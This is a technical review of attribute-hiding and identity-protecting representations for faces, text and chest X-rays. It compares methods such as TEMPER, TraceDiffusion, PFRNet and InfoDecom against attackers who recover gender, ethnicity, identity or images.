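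The attributes reveal more about identity than the attack did. Gender was one of the 40 attributes, and a classifier predicted it from the public code with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for always guessing "female". By Fano's inequality, the code therefore holds at least 0.73 bits about gender, and so at least that much about identity. An attack that tries to name individuals measures little of this leak, because knowing only a person's gender still leaves about 5,000 candidates. By the same inequality, the attacker's 0.9% accuracy gives a lower bound of only 0.05 bits on the leak.

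Forty attributes together narrow the search considerably. *TraceDiffusion* reports a baseline that matches CelebA photographs by their attribute labels alone, and the closest match shows the same person 20.5% of the time. An attacker with a labelled photo collection might therefore do considerably better than 0.9% by predicting the attributes from Klein and Nabi's public code and matching on them. The comparison is rough, because the predicted attributes would be less accurate than the labels and the two tests differ.

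Klein and Nabi compared how well each attribute could be read from the two codes. The public code was better by 16 percentage points for smiling and by 19 for an open mouth, which change from one picture to the next. The private code was better for traits that tend to stay with a person, by 2.6 points for gender, 3.3 for baldness and 4.1 for a moustache. The private code's leads are small because both codes contain the stable traits, even though each code has an adversary meant to keep out the other's information.

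### The size of the identity code

*TraceDiffusion* (November 2026) generates synthetic pictures that an owner could share in place of real ones. It uses a class code, which records attributes or diagnoses, and an identity code. One encoder learns to predict the attributes, and the other learns to tell whether two pictures show the same person. A CLUB penalty on each encoder reduces the information that the class code contains about identity and that the identity code contains about the attributes.

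Its experiments give the clearest evidence on code size. The attribute score in the table measures how well linear classifiers rank faces with an attribute above faces without it, and guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows how often the nearest identity code belongs to the same person. The people in the test photographs were not in the training data.

| Numbers in identity code | Penalty | Attribute score | Same person found |
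|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | None | 0.890 | 80.8% |
| 512 | CLUB | 0.840 | 78.4% |
| 64 | CLUB | 0.678 | 75.5% |
| 32 | None | 0.815 | 73.9% |
| 32 | CLUB | 0.640 | 71.8% |
| 8 | None | 0.780 | 40.3% |
| 32 | CLUB, much stronger | 0.649 | 7.6% |
| 512 | Gradient reversal | 0.640 | 1.7% |

Shortening the code and adding the CLUB penalty lowered the attribute score far more together than either did alone. Shortening the code from 512 to 32 numbers without a penalty lowered the score by 0.075, and adding CLUB at 512 numbers lowered it by 0.050. Doing both lowered it by 0.250, but also reduced performance at finding the same person by nine points. The explanation in *TraceDiffusion* is that estimators like CLUB become unreliable for long codes, and that a short code cannot hold both identity and 40 attributes.

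Even a short code has room for all of this information, so the second half of that explanation is not literally true. At ordinary precision, 32 numbers take up about 1,000 bits, while 40 yes-or-no attributes need at most 40 bits and telling 10,177 people apart needs 13.3. But a short code does seem to make it harder for training to fit everything in, and easier for CLUB's model to detect what is there. PFRNet did not depend on code size in this way, perhaps because it had to move only one attribute and compared simple averages.

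The last two rows of the table show the collapse that too strong a penalty can cause. Gradient reversal and CLUB with five times the weight and additional training steps both destroyed the identity code, while their attribute scores stayed near 0.64, the same as the chosen model's. The encoder therefore lost almost all the identity information before it lost the remaining attribute information. Judged only by attribute score, these models would have seemed as good as the chosen one.

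*TraceDiffusion* therefore checks both properties before it trains the image generator. It aims for an attribute score of about 0.5, with a limit of 0.55 in some experiments. The chosen face encoder scores 0.64, above that limit. The chest X-ray encoder scores 0.529, below it, compared with 0.706 without CLUB, and the CLUB penalty hardly affected its ability to find the same patient.

The CLUB penalty also reduced the identity information in the class code. The nearest class code belonged to the same person 7.6% of the time without the penalty and 4.1% with it, while the attribute score fell from 0.894 to 0.865. The class code could stay long, at 512 numbers, because it is meant to hold as many attributes as possible.

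Some systems need an even larger attribute code. In *Identity-Decoupled Anonymization for Visual Evidence in Multi-modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) propose disguising faces in photographs that an AI model retrieves to answer a question. Their system swaps the identity code for one from a different person and generates a new face. The attribute code must preserve gaze, pose and background, so they keep it as a grid with 512 numbers at every position. This leaves far more room for traces of the original person than a short list of numbers would, and they call imperfect separation the greatest threat to the system's privacy.

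The method penalises the mutual information between the identity and attribute codes. It estimates this quantity with MINE, which the paper describes as an upper bound, although it is a lower bound. A second penalty makes an attribute predictor insensitive to changes in the identity code. This helps keep attribute information out of the identity code, but the danger to the person in the photograph comes from identity information left in the attribute code.

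### Steering an image away from its source

*TraceDiffusion* trains two diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing a little predicted noise at a time. One model receives the class code and the other the identity code of the same source photograph. At each step, the system combines their predictions c and i as

c + w (c − i)

With w = −1, this equals i, and the system tries to reproduce the source person. With w = 0, it uses only the class code. With w = 1, the setting for the main experiments, it moves away from what the identity model would generate. If the identity code also contained hair colour, the subtraction would push the image away from the right hair colour too, so the generator depends on the identity code being separate from other attributes.

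The system also gets the starting noise from the source photograph, by running the identity model backwards to find the noise that would produce it. This lets an auditor trace every synthetic picture to a named original and check that the person is no longer recognisable. A separately trained detector did this check by comparing each synthetic picture with the whole training set, using a threshold at which about 5% of real photographs of new people also match.

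| | Faces: source person | Faces: someone else | X-rays: source patient | X-rays: someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures of new people | – | 5.4% | – | 5.5% |
| Identity model, w = −1 | 96.9% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 5.8% |
| Class model, w = 0 | 40.3% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 15.3% |
| Steered away, w = 1 | 1.3% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 24.3% |

On CelebA, steering reduced matches with the source from 96.9% to 1.3% without producing more matches with other people than real photographs do. However, much of the identity it removed came from the starting noise. When the class model started from random noise instead, only 0.7% of its faces matched the source, even without steering. Steering is therefore needed mainly because the system is designed to start from traceable noise.

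The figure of 1.3% also depends on the detector. *TraceDiffusion*'s own network, which decides whether two pictures show the same person, still matched 32.5% of the steered faces to the source photograph. For X-rays, it matched 47.3%, while the separate detector matched 0.1%. *TraceDiffusion* treats its own network as the more cautious of the two. Some of the network's matches are surely false alarms, since it is wrong about 12% of the time on ordinary pairs of faces, but the experiment doesn't establish that all of them are.

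### When attributes help to identify the person

*TraceDiffusion* measured utility by training classifiers on the synthetic images and testing them on real ones. It reports the same ranking measure as before, as a percentage.

| Training pictures | Faces | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 93.73 | 79.31 |
| Steered, random start | 91.99 | 74.28 |
| Steered, start from source | 91.86 | 70.50 |

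Traceability alone, which comes from starting with a source photograph, lowered scores by 0.12 points on faces and 3.78 on X-rays. Compared with training on real pictures, the traceable version scored 1.9 points lower on faces and 8.8 lower on X-rays.

The difference between face images and chest X-rays depends on which attributes identify a person. None of the 40 face attributes lost as much as one point from the traceable start. In chest X-rays, the shape of the heart and lungs identifies the patient, and doctors look at that same shape. An enlarged heart, for instance, appears across images of the same patient, so the identity encoder learns it, and steering away from the patient's identity weakens the sign of disease. The score for an enlarged heart fell by 6.0 points.

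*TraceDiffusion* attributes the loss mainly to long-lasting findings of this kind. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest loss, 7.2 points, was for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Consolidation often comes from pneumonia and clears up, so it should reveal little about the patient's identity. The linear classifiers had found almost no diagnostic information in the X-ray identity code, with a score of 0.529, yet subtracting the identity model's prediction still damaged diagnostic information in the images. Either the code held diagnostic information that a linear classifier cannot detect, or the steering changes more of the image than the code describes.

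Steering also made the X-rays more similar to those of other patients. Of the steered X-rays, 24.3% matched a different person in the training set, compared with 5.5% of real X-rays from new patients. The class model's rate was already 15.3% without steering, and no value of w between 0 and 1.5 lowered the rate to that of real X-rays. The shared data can therefore still include images that match a patient whose scan was not the source.

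## What newly trained attackers recover, 2018 to 2026

An encoder that defeats its training adversary may only have moved the private attribute to a part of the code that the adversary doesn't use. Suppose a code has two numbers, and the adversary predicts gender from the first and gives the second no weight. The encoder can make the first number random and store gender in the second. The adversary's accuracy then drops to 50%, the designer's goal, but the code still leaks the full 1 bit. With more training the adversary would learn to use the second number, but by then the encoder may have moved gender again. An attacker who trains a new classifier after the encoder is frozen has an easier job, because the codes no longer change.

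### Adversaries at chance

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) measured how much information an adversary used in training can miss. They trained an encoder to predict whether a tweet's writer had added a happy or an unhappy emoji, and an adversary to predict the writer's race. The race labels were estimates based on the writer's location and choice of words. The 166,000 training tweets were balanced on both labels, so a random guess at either would be right half the time.

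After 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted race correctly 49.0% of the time, which suggested no leak. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on another 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen. Without adversarial training, attackers reached 64.5%, so the training had removed some information about race but left a good deal. By Fano's inequality, 59.7% accuracy means a leak of at least 0.03 bits, which is small.

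Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder had removed the private attributes only from the tweets it trained on. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy was between 58% and 64% across tasks and attributes, so the codes for the training tweets leaked the attributes too. Neither a larger adversary nor giving the adversary more weight helped hide race in the emoji task. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder failed to learn its task.

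### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov's gender networks also learned race and identity, which they call "overlearning". In one experiment, they trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then tried to predict race from the codes of faces from four groups. Attackers were right 61% to 62% of the time, about as often as with a network trained on all four groups, and well above the 43% expected from guessing. A training adversary could not have prevented this, because it can only learn to detect attributes that vary in its training data.

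Encoders were trained on photographs of 500 people to predict gender while hiding identity. One was trained against an adversary. Another was trained with a penalty on the mutual information between its code and identity, and a further penalty on the information the code kept about the image as a whole.

| Protection | Gender accuracy | Attacker on identity | Attacker with converted codes |
|---|---|---|---|
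| None | 98.8% | 33.7% | – |
| Training adversary | 97.9% | 30.2% | 40.4% |
| Mutual information penalty | 97.7% | 10.6% | 16.4% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 1.4% | – |

For the last column, the attacker first trains a separate network to recognise people from photographs. A small converter is then trained to turn each protected code into the features this network would compute from the same photograph, and a classifier predicts identity from the converted features. The published gain for the training adversary is 12.2 points, which would put the accuracy at 42.5% instead of 40.4%. With either figure, the attack on adversarially protected codes was more accurate than the plain attack on unprotected ones, so the 33.7% for unprotected codes probably underestimates what an attacker could recover.

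The penalty did much better than the adversary here, with almost the same gender accuracy. Song and Shmatikov attribute the penalty's resistance to conversion to the part that removes information about the image from the code. On other tasks, the penalty usually reduced accuracy more than the adversary did.

Earlier tests of adversarial training had found less leakage, partly because their attacker was logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the adversary the encoder had already learned to defeat. Increasing the adversary's weight did not reliably reduce leakage, and on one face dataset it made race easier for a new attacker to recover.

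### Comparing codes instead of classifying them

An attacker can also use the recognition system's own comparison function. In *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, Osorio-Roig and colleagues assumed that the attacker has some photographs of men and women and can run the protection method on them. The attacker compares an intercepted code with all the resulting codes, averages the ten highest similarity scores for each gender, and picks the gender with the higher average.

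The comparison attack was tested on PFRNet, which matches the statistics of men's and women's codes, and on PE-MIU, which cuts a face template into blocks and stores them in random order. An ordinary classifier relies on each number being in a fixed position, so shuffling makes it less accurate. But the recognition system has to realign the blocks to compare two people, so the attacker doesn't have to work out their order. Averaged over the pairs of datasets tested, the comparison attack identified gender from PE-MIU codes 89% of the time, compared with about 60% for the best type of ordinary classifier.

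For PFRNet the advantage was much smaller, about 80% against 75%. In one pairing, an ordinary support vector classifier trained on CelebA identified gender from PFRNet's Adience codes 86% of the time, while the comparison attack reached 73%. PFRNet's own linear test on Adience had been wrong half the time.

### How TEMPER works

Öztürk and colleagues designed TEMPER for face-recognition networks that are already in use. Such a network turns each face into an embedding of 512 numbers, and TEMPER converts the embedding into a shorter public code to store and compare. Each number in the public code is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers plus a constant, and TEMPER then scales the code to length 1.

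During training, this linear map is part of an autoencoder with two codes. The public code has k numbers, with k between 12 and 256 in the experiments. A separate network computes a private code of 32 numbers for the attribute, and a penalty pulls the private codes of people with the same attribute value towards a common centre. A decoder rebuilds the embedding from both codes. The objective does not penalise the mutual information between the two codes. After training, the system keeps only the linear map.

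The map starts from the principal components of 500,000 embeddings, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The public code therefore distinguishes people fairly well before training begins, although computing these components uses no gender or ethnicity labels.

An adversary then learns to predict the attribute from the public code, and the map learns to raise the entropy of the adversary's predictions, as in Roy and Boddeti's method. The adversary consists of a linear classifier and a larger neural network. It takes three training steps for every step of the map, and it trains on both current codes and codes stored from earlier steps, so that it can still detect the attribute where earlier codes held it. The program also rescales each number in the code to the same average and spread across a batch before the adversary receives it. Otherwise, the map could raise the entropy simply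 by moving all the codes closer together.

Entropy alone has a useless solution, which is to give everyone the same public code. Training therefore also minimises

average over pairs of photographs of the same person of (r·r′ − x·x′)²

where x and x′ are the two embeddings and r and r′ are their public codes. All of them have length 1, so each product is a similarity score with a maximum of 1. If everyone had the same public code, r·r′ would always be 1. For two photographs whose embeddings have a similarity of 0.7, the penalty would then be 0.09. In the full objective this term has a weight of 100, and the entropy has an adjustable weight λ.

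### Eleven methods in the same test

Öztürk and colleagues compared TEMPER with ten earlier methods, applying all of them to embeddings from the same recognition network. They trained every method on VGGFace2, a collection of celebrity photographs, then measured recognition and gender leakage on IJB-C, and ethnicity leakage on RFW, which has four ethnic groups.

For each finished method, they trained four types of attacker on its VGGFace2 codes: logistic regression, a neural network with four hidden layers, a support vector classifier and a nearest-neighbour vote. Leakage is the balanced accuracy of the best attacker on people not in its training data. Guessing would give 50% for gender and 25% for ethnicity, and they count scores up to 2.5 points above these levels as "near chance".

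The true match rate is the share of genuine pairs the system accepts, and the false match rate is the share of impostor pairs it accepts. Without protection, the true match rate was 97.6% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and attackers identified gender with 96.0% balanced accuracy and ethnicity with 90.0%. The table gives each method's highest true match rate within a leakage limit, at the false match rate shown in the heading.

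| Method | Gender ≤ 52.5%, 1 in 1,000 | Gender ≤ 52.5%, 1 in 10,000 | Gender ≤ 60%, 1 in 1,000 | Ethnicity ≤ 27.5%, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 71.0% | 94.2% | 79.6% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 64.2% | 80.0% | none |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 56.8% | 87.9% | none |
| Multi-IVE | 15.7% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 20.8% |
| Deep variational privacy funnel | 8.2% | 3.0% | 32.7% | 8.1% |
| PFRNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
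| Principal components only | 5.1% | 0.7% | 82.3% | 37.3% |
| Random coordinates only | 4.0% | 0.5% | 69.1% | 31.5% |

"None" means no tested setting met the limit. FaRM is a four-layer network that spreads out the codes within each group, and Multi-IVE deletes the principal components that best predict the attribute. LEACE, INLP, PASS and SensitiveNets, which are not in the table, had no setting with gender leakage below 70%.

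TEMPER did best in every column, but with gender prediction near chance and a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the system rejected 17.6% of genuine pairs, compared with 2.4% without protection. One FaRM setting had gender leakage of 51.0%, slightly lower than any TEMPER setting, but its true match rate was 66.8% at the same false match rate.

TEMPER's lead over FaRM is probably real. When Öztürk and colleagues resampled the 3,531 people in IJB-C a thousand times, the difference stayed positive at the 95% level. However, they chose each method's best setting on the test data, which favours methods with more settings. TEMPER had 35 for gender, FaRM 15 and PE-MIU five.

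The ethnicity result is weaker. When attackers were trained on half of the people in the test collection and tested on the other half, every TEMPER setting tried leaked more than 27.5%, with the two lowest at 28.7% and 30.0%. For the setting chosen under a looser limit of 40%, leakage rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, which was worse than for PE-MIU, FaRM or Multi-IVE. Ethnicity leakage therefore stayed near chance only against attackers trained on VGGFace2. Under the stronger attack, gender leakage stayed near chance for one setting and rose slightly above chance, to 53.6%, for another.

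Removing gender information also made false match rates more equal. With a single threshold for everyone and an overall false match rate of 1 in 1,000, women's false match rate was 1.8 times men's without protection and 1.1 times men's with a TEMPER setting that leaked 57% on gender. But the protected system rejected more genuine pairs of both genders, 7.8% for women and 4.5% for men.

### What the simple controls achieve

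The last two rows of the comparison are controls that use no attribute labels. One keeps the strongest principal components of the embedding and the other keeps randomly chosen coordinates. Most of the methods trained specifically to remove gender did no better than these controls.

Keeping 22 principal components reduced gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, while keeping 128 left it at 93.4%. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the true match rate was 82.3% with 22 components and 97.0% with 128. At every limit on gender leakage above near chance, principal components alone had a higher true match rate than at least seven of the ten earlier methods.

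Multi-IVE, which uses gender labels to choose components, kept 128 of the 512 and leaked 75.2%, with a true match rate of 90.2% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Keeping just the 42 strongest components leaked less (70.7%) and recognised people better, with a true match rate of 92.0% at the same false match rate. However, the controls could not bring leakage near chance without losing most of the system's ability to recognise people.

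### Which parts of TEMPER matter

Öztürk and colleagues removed parts of TEMPER to see which mattered. These results are for gender, with a public code of 42 numbers and λ = 30. "Autoencoder" means the decoder, the private code and their penalties.

| Version | True match rate at 1 in 1,000 | Gender leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.0% | 51.7% |
| No autoencoder | 81.1% | 52.6% |
| No autoencoder or stored codes | 84.0% | 52.4% |
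| No autoencoder, stored codes or similarity term | 70.9% | 53.6% |
| No stored codes or similarity term | 77.4% | 51.2% |
| Random start | 81.9% | 65.8% |
| Random start, no stored codes or similarity term | 1.7% | 71.8% |
| Principal components only, no training | 92.0% | 70.7% |

The starting point had the largest effect on leakage. From a random start, the full method recognised people just as well but leaked 14 points more. Raising λ from 3 to 30 then increased leakage from 54.6% to 65.8%. Logistic regression predicted gender from these codes no better than chance, but the neural network recovered it. The stronger penalty seems to have pushed gender into a form that the training adversary missed, much as in the example of the two numbers.

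The similarity term mainly preserved recognition accuracy. Without the autoencoder and stored codes, adding the term raised the true match rate from 70.9% to 84.0% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. With ethnicity as the private attribute and λ = 3, it raised the true match rate from 41.0% to 83.9% at the same false match rate. The stored codes were meant to stop the map from moving the attribute around, but they did not improve results at equal leakage.

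The private code contributed little, so TEMPER's success is weak evidence for using two codes. Removing the whole autoencoder from the full method increased gender leakage by less than one point and hardly changed recognition. However, all three training runs stayed near chance with the autoencoder, compared with one in three without it. With 22 numbers and λ = 3, leakage fell from 96.0% to 52.2%, and 86% of that reduction came from keeping fewer principal components.

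In another variant, the adversary received public codes with random noise added, but the system stored the codes without noise. The adversary's balanced accuracy was at most 51.8% across four values of λ. A neural network trained afterwards on the stored codes was right at least 62.2% of the time.

### Rebuilding the photograph

An attacker who can rebuild a photograph does not have to decide in advance which attribute to look for. This is a particular risk in split inference, which Osia and colleagues proposed and in which a phone sends a network's intermediate features to a server. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes two kinds of reconstruction attack. In one, the attacker starts with an arbitrary image, runs it through a copy of the phone's layers, and adjusts the pixels until its features match the intercepted ones. A penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring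 pixels keeps the result looking like a photograph. In the other, the attacker trains a decoder on many images and their features, so that it can turn features back into images.

Image generators make these attacks stronger. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) used a diffusion model trained on a large image collection to guide the search towards realistic pictures. The attack did better than earlier ones and recovered close likenesses from deep layers of large vision models, even though designers had often expected those layers to discard most visual detail.

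Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *PrivaScissors*, used CLUB to defend against reconstruction. They trained a generator g to rebuild the image x from the features z, and assumed that the image varies around the generator's output with a variance of 1. In natural units, CLUB then becomes half the difference between two average errors:

½ [average of ‖x′ − g(z)‖² − average of ‖x − g(z)‖²]

Here x′ is a different image chosen at random. The phone's layers learn to lower this quantity, so that the rebuilt picture is no closer to the original than to x′.

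Duan and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, small pictures of ten kinds of object, with only one layer on the phone. Structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images, was 0.16 between the originals and the reconstructions, at 76.6% task accuracy. Adding random noise to the features instead gave a similarity of 0.32 at almost the same accuracy. The decoder attack was trained on only 40 labelled images, so it is a weak test, but they report that the defence also worked against attackers with more images. The defence also worked against an attacker who had the phone's layer and adjusted pixels to match the features.

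They also proved a lower bound on the attacker's error. The bound includes the divergence between the generator's predictions and the true distribution of images, and nobody can calculate that divergence for real photographs.

### InfoDecom

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, aimed for a guarantee that can be calculated. Their method also assumes a phone that runs only the first few layers of the network, whose features retain most of the picture. Protecting all of that detail would take a lot of noise, so they remove some of the detail before adding noise.

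The phone divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each into 64 frequency coefficients, as JPEG compression does. It discards the strongest coefficients (10 by default), which are mostly the low frequencies that carry the shapes and shading people see. The network learns its task from the fine detail that remains.

Training then adds λ times the average squared distance between the features of two randomly chosen images to the task loss. Deng and colleagues derived this term from the idea behind CLUB, but they do not compute CLUB or any other estimate of mutual information. Shorter distances do not necessarily mean less information. If the phone divided all its features by ten, the squared distances would fall a hundredfold, but anyone could recover the original features by multiplying by ten.

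Finally, the phone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ = det(JᵀJ)^(1/2d) / (e^F √(2πe))

The matrix J records how much each feature changes when each pixel value changes, and d is the number of pixel values. F is the target level of a privacy measure called FSInfo, and a lower F means more noise. This formula does not prevent the rescaling problem, because dividing the features by ten also divides σ by ten.

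### What the FSInfo guarantee covers

FSInfo comes from *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers. It is based on Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the noisy features responds to a small change in the image. Fisher information sets a minimum mean squared error for any unbiased estimator, meaning an attacker whose guesses are correct on average for every possible image. Working backwards from the noise formula, this minimum is

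e^(−2F) / (2πe)

At the default F = −1, that comes to 0.43 per pixel value, on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1.

Realistic attackers are biased. A trained decoder favours pictures that resemble its training data, which lowers its error. Even an attacker who ignored the features and always submitted the same average picture would have an error of about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, well below the supposed minimum of 0.43. The guarantee is therefore of little use for judging the risk from the attackers that a phone owner should worry about.

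Measurements on CIFAR-10 support this. Unless the table lists other values, F is −1, λ is 10 and the phone keeps 54 coefficients. The attacker is a decoder trained on pairs of images and features.

| Setting | Task accuracy | Attacker's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 73.3% | 0.0843 |
| 41 coefficients kept | 69.1% | 0.1497 |
| 32 coefficients kept | 36.5% | 0.2337 |
| 18 coefficients kept | 10.0% | 0.2492 |
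| All coefficients kept | 62.7% | 0.0849 |
| No distance term | 74.5% | 0.0835 |
| No noise | 72.7% | 0.0826 |
| More noise, F = −2 | 68.7% | 0.0878 |

With 18 coefficients, the classifier did no better than chance on the ten classes, and the attacker's error was about the same as if it had output one average picture for every image. At the default setting, the attacker's error was a third as large, so its decoder recovered a good part of each image. Changing F from −0.5 to −2 raises the theoretical minimum error twentyfold, but the attacker's error rose by only 5%, from 0.0837 to 0.0878.

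The frequency step seems the most useful part. It raised task accuracy by about ten points at nearly the same reconstruction error, because the phone needed less noise to reach the target. The distance term and the noise each changed the attacker's error by 2% or less.

Deng and colleagues found that InfoDecom had a better trade-off between accuracy and reconstruction error than four other defences, on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity faces. On faces, the default setting had 96.9% task accuracy and an attack error of 0.194. When the phone kept 32 coefficients or fewer, the error rose to 1.10. A plain mid-grey image cannot have an error above 1 on this scale, so these reconstructions were less accurate than plain grey. Deng and colleagues tested only trained decoders, reasoning that these usually do better than attacks that adjust pixels.

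Pixel error is also a poor measure of how much the features reveal about identity. Deng and colleagues define the private information as whatever makes a picture recognisable to a human. They justify removing low frequencies by citing earlier findings that neural networks can still recognise faces without many of them. A server could therefore identify a person from the features even if it failed to rebuild a face that looks right to a human.

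### What a sound test needs

A defence needs to be tested against several kinds of attacker, because it can stop one and leave another unaffected. In the TEMPER comparison, LEACE reduced the balanced accuracy of logistic regression on gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a neural network still reached 96.0%, compared with 95.8% on unprotected embeddings. An attack can also fail because of its training. Öztürk and colleagues describe a deep network that assigned every face to the majority gender until they rescaled its inputs and gave both genders equal weight.

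The attackers should also know how the defence works. PE-MIU looked strong until Öztürk and colleagues built an attacker that recovers the original order of the blocks using a model of unprotected embeddings. For blocks of 32 numbers or more, this brought leakage to within 11 points of the unprotected level. Many tests still omit attackers who adapt. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), a defence for hospitals that train a medical imaging network together, trained separate reconstructors for protected and unprotected features. The reconstructors used only features saved from the first round of training, and the experiments did not test an attacker who adapts over several rounds.

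Elazar and Goldberg recommend testing on examples the encoder did not train on, where their own attacker did better. For faces, the test should also use people the attacker has not seen, but the attacker should train on photographs that resemble the ones under attack, as the ethnicity results for TEMPER show.

An evaluation has to compare leakage with guessing and with a control, such as keeping fewer principal components, and check that the method passes a recognition test at the same setting. At their strongest settings, PFRNet and the deep variational privacy funnel both had gender leakage near chance, but they accepted fewer than 0.1% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The funnel's codes had become so alike that their average similarity was 0.995 whether the photographs showed the same person or different people.
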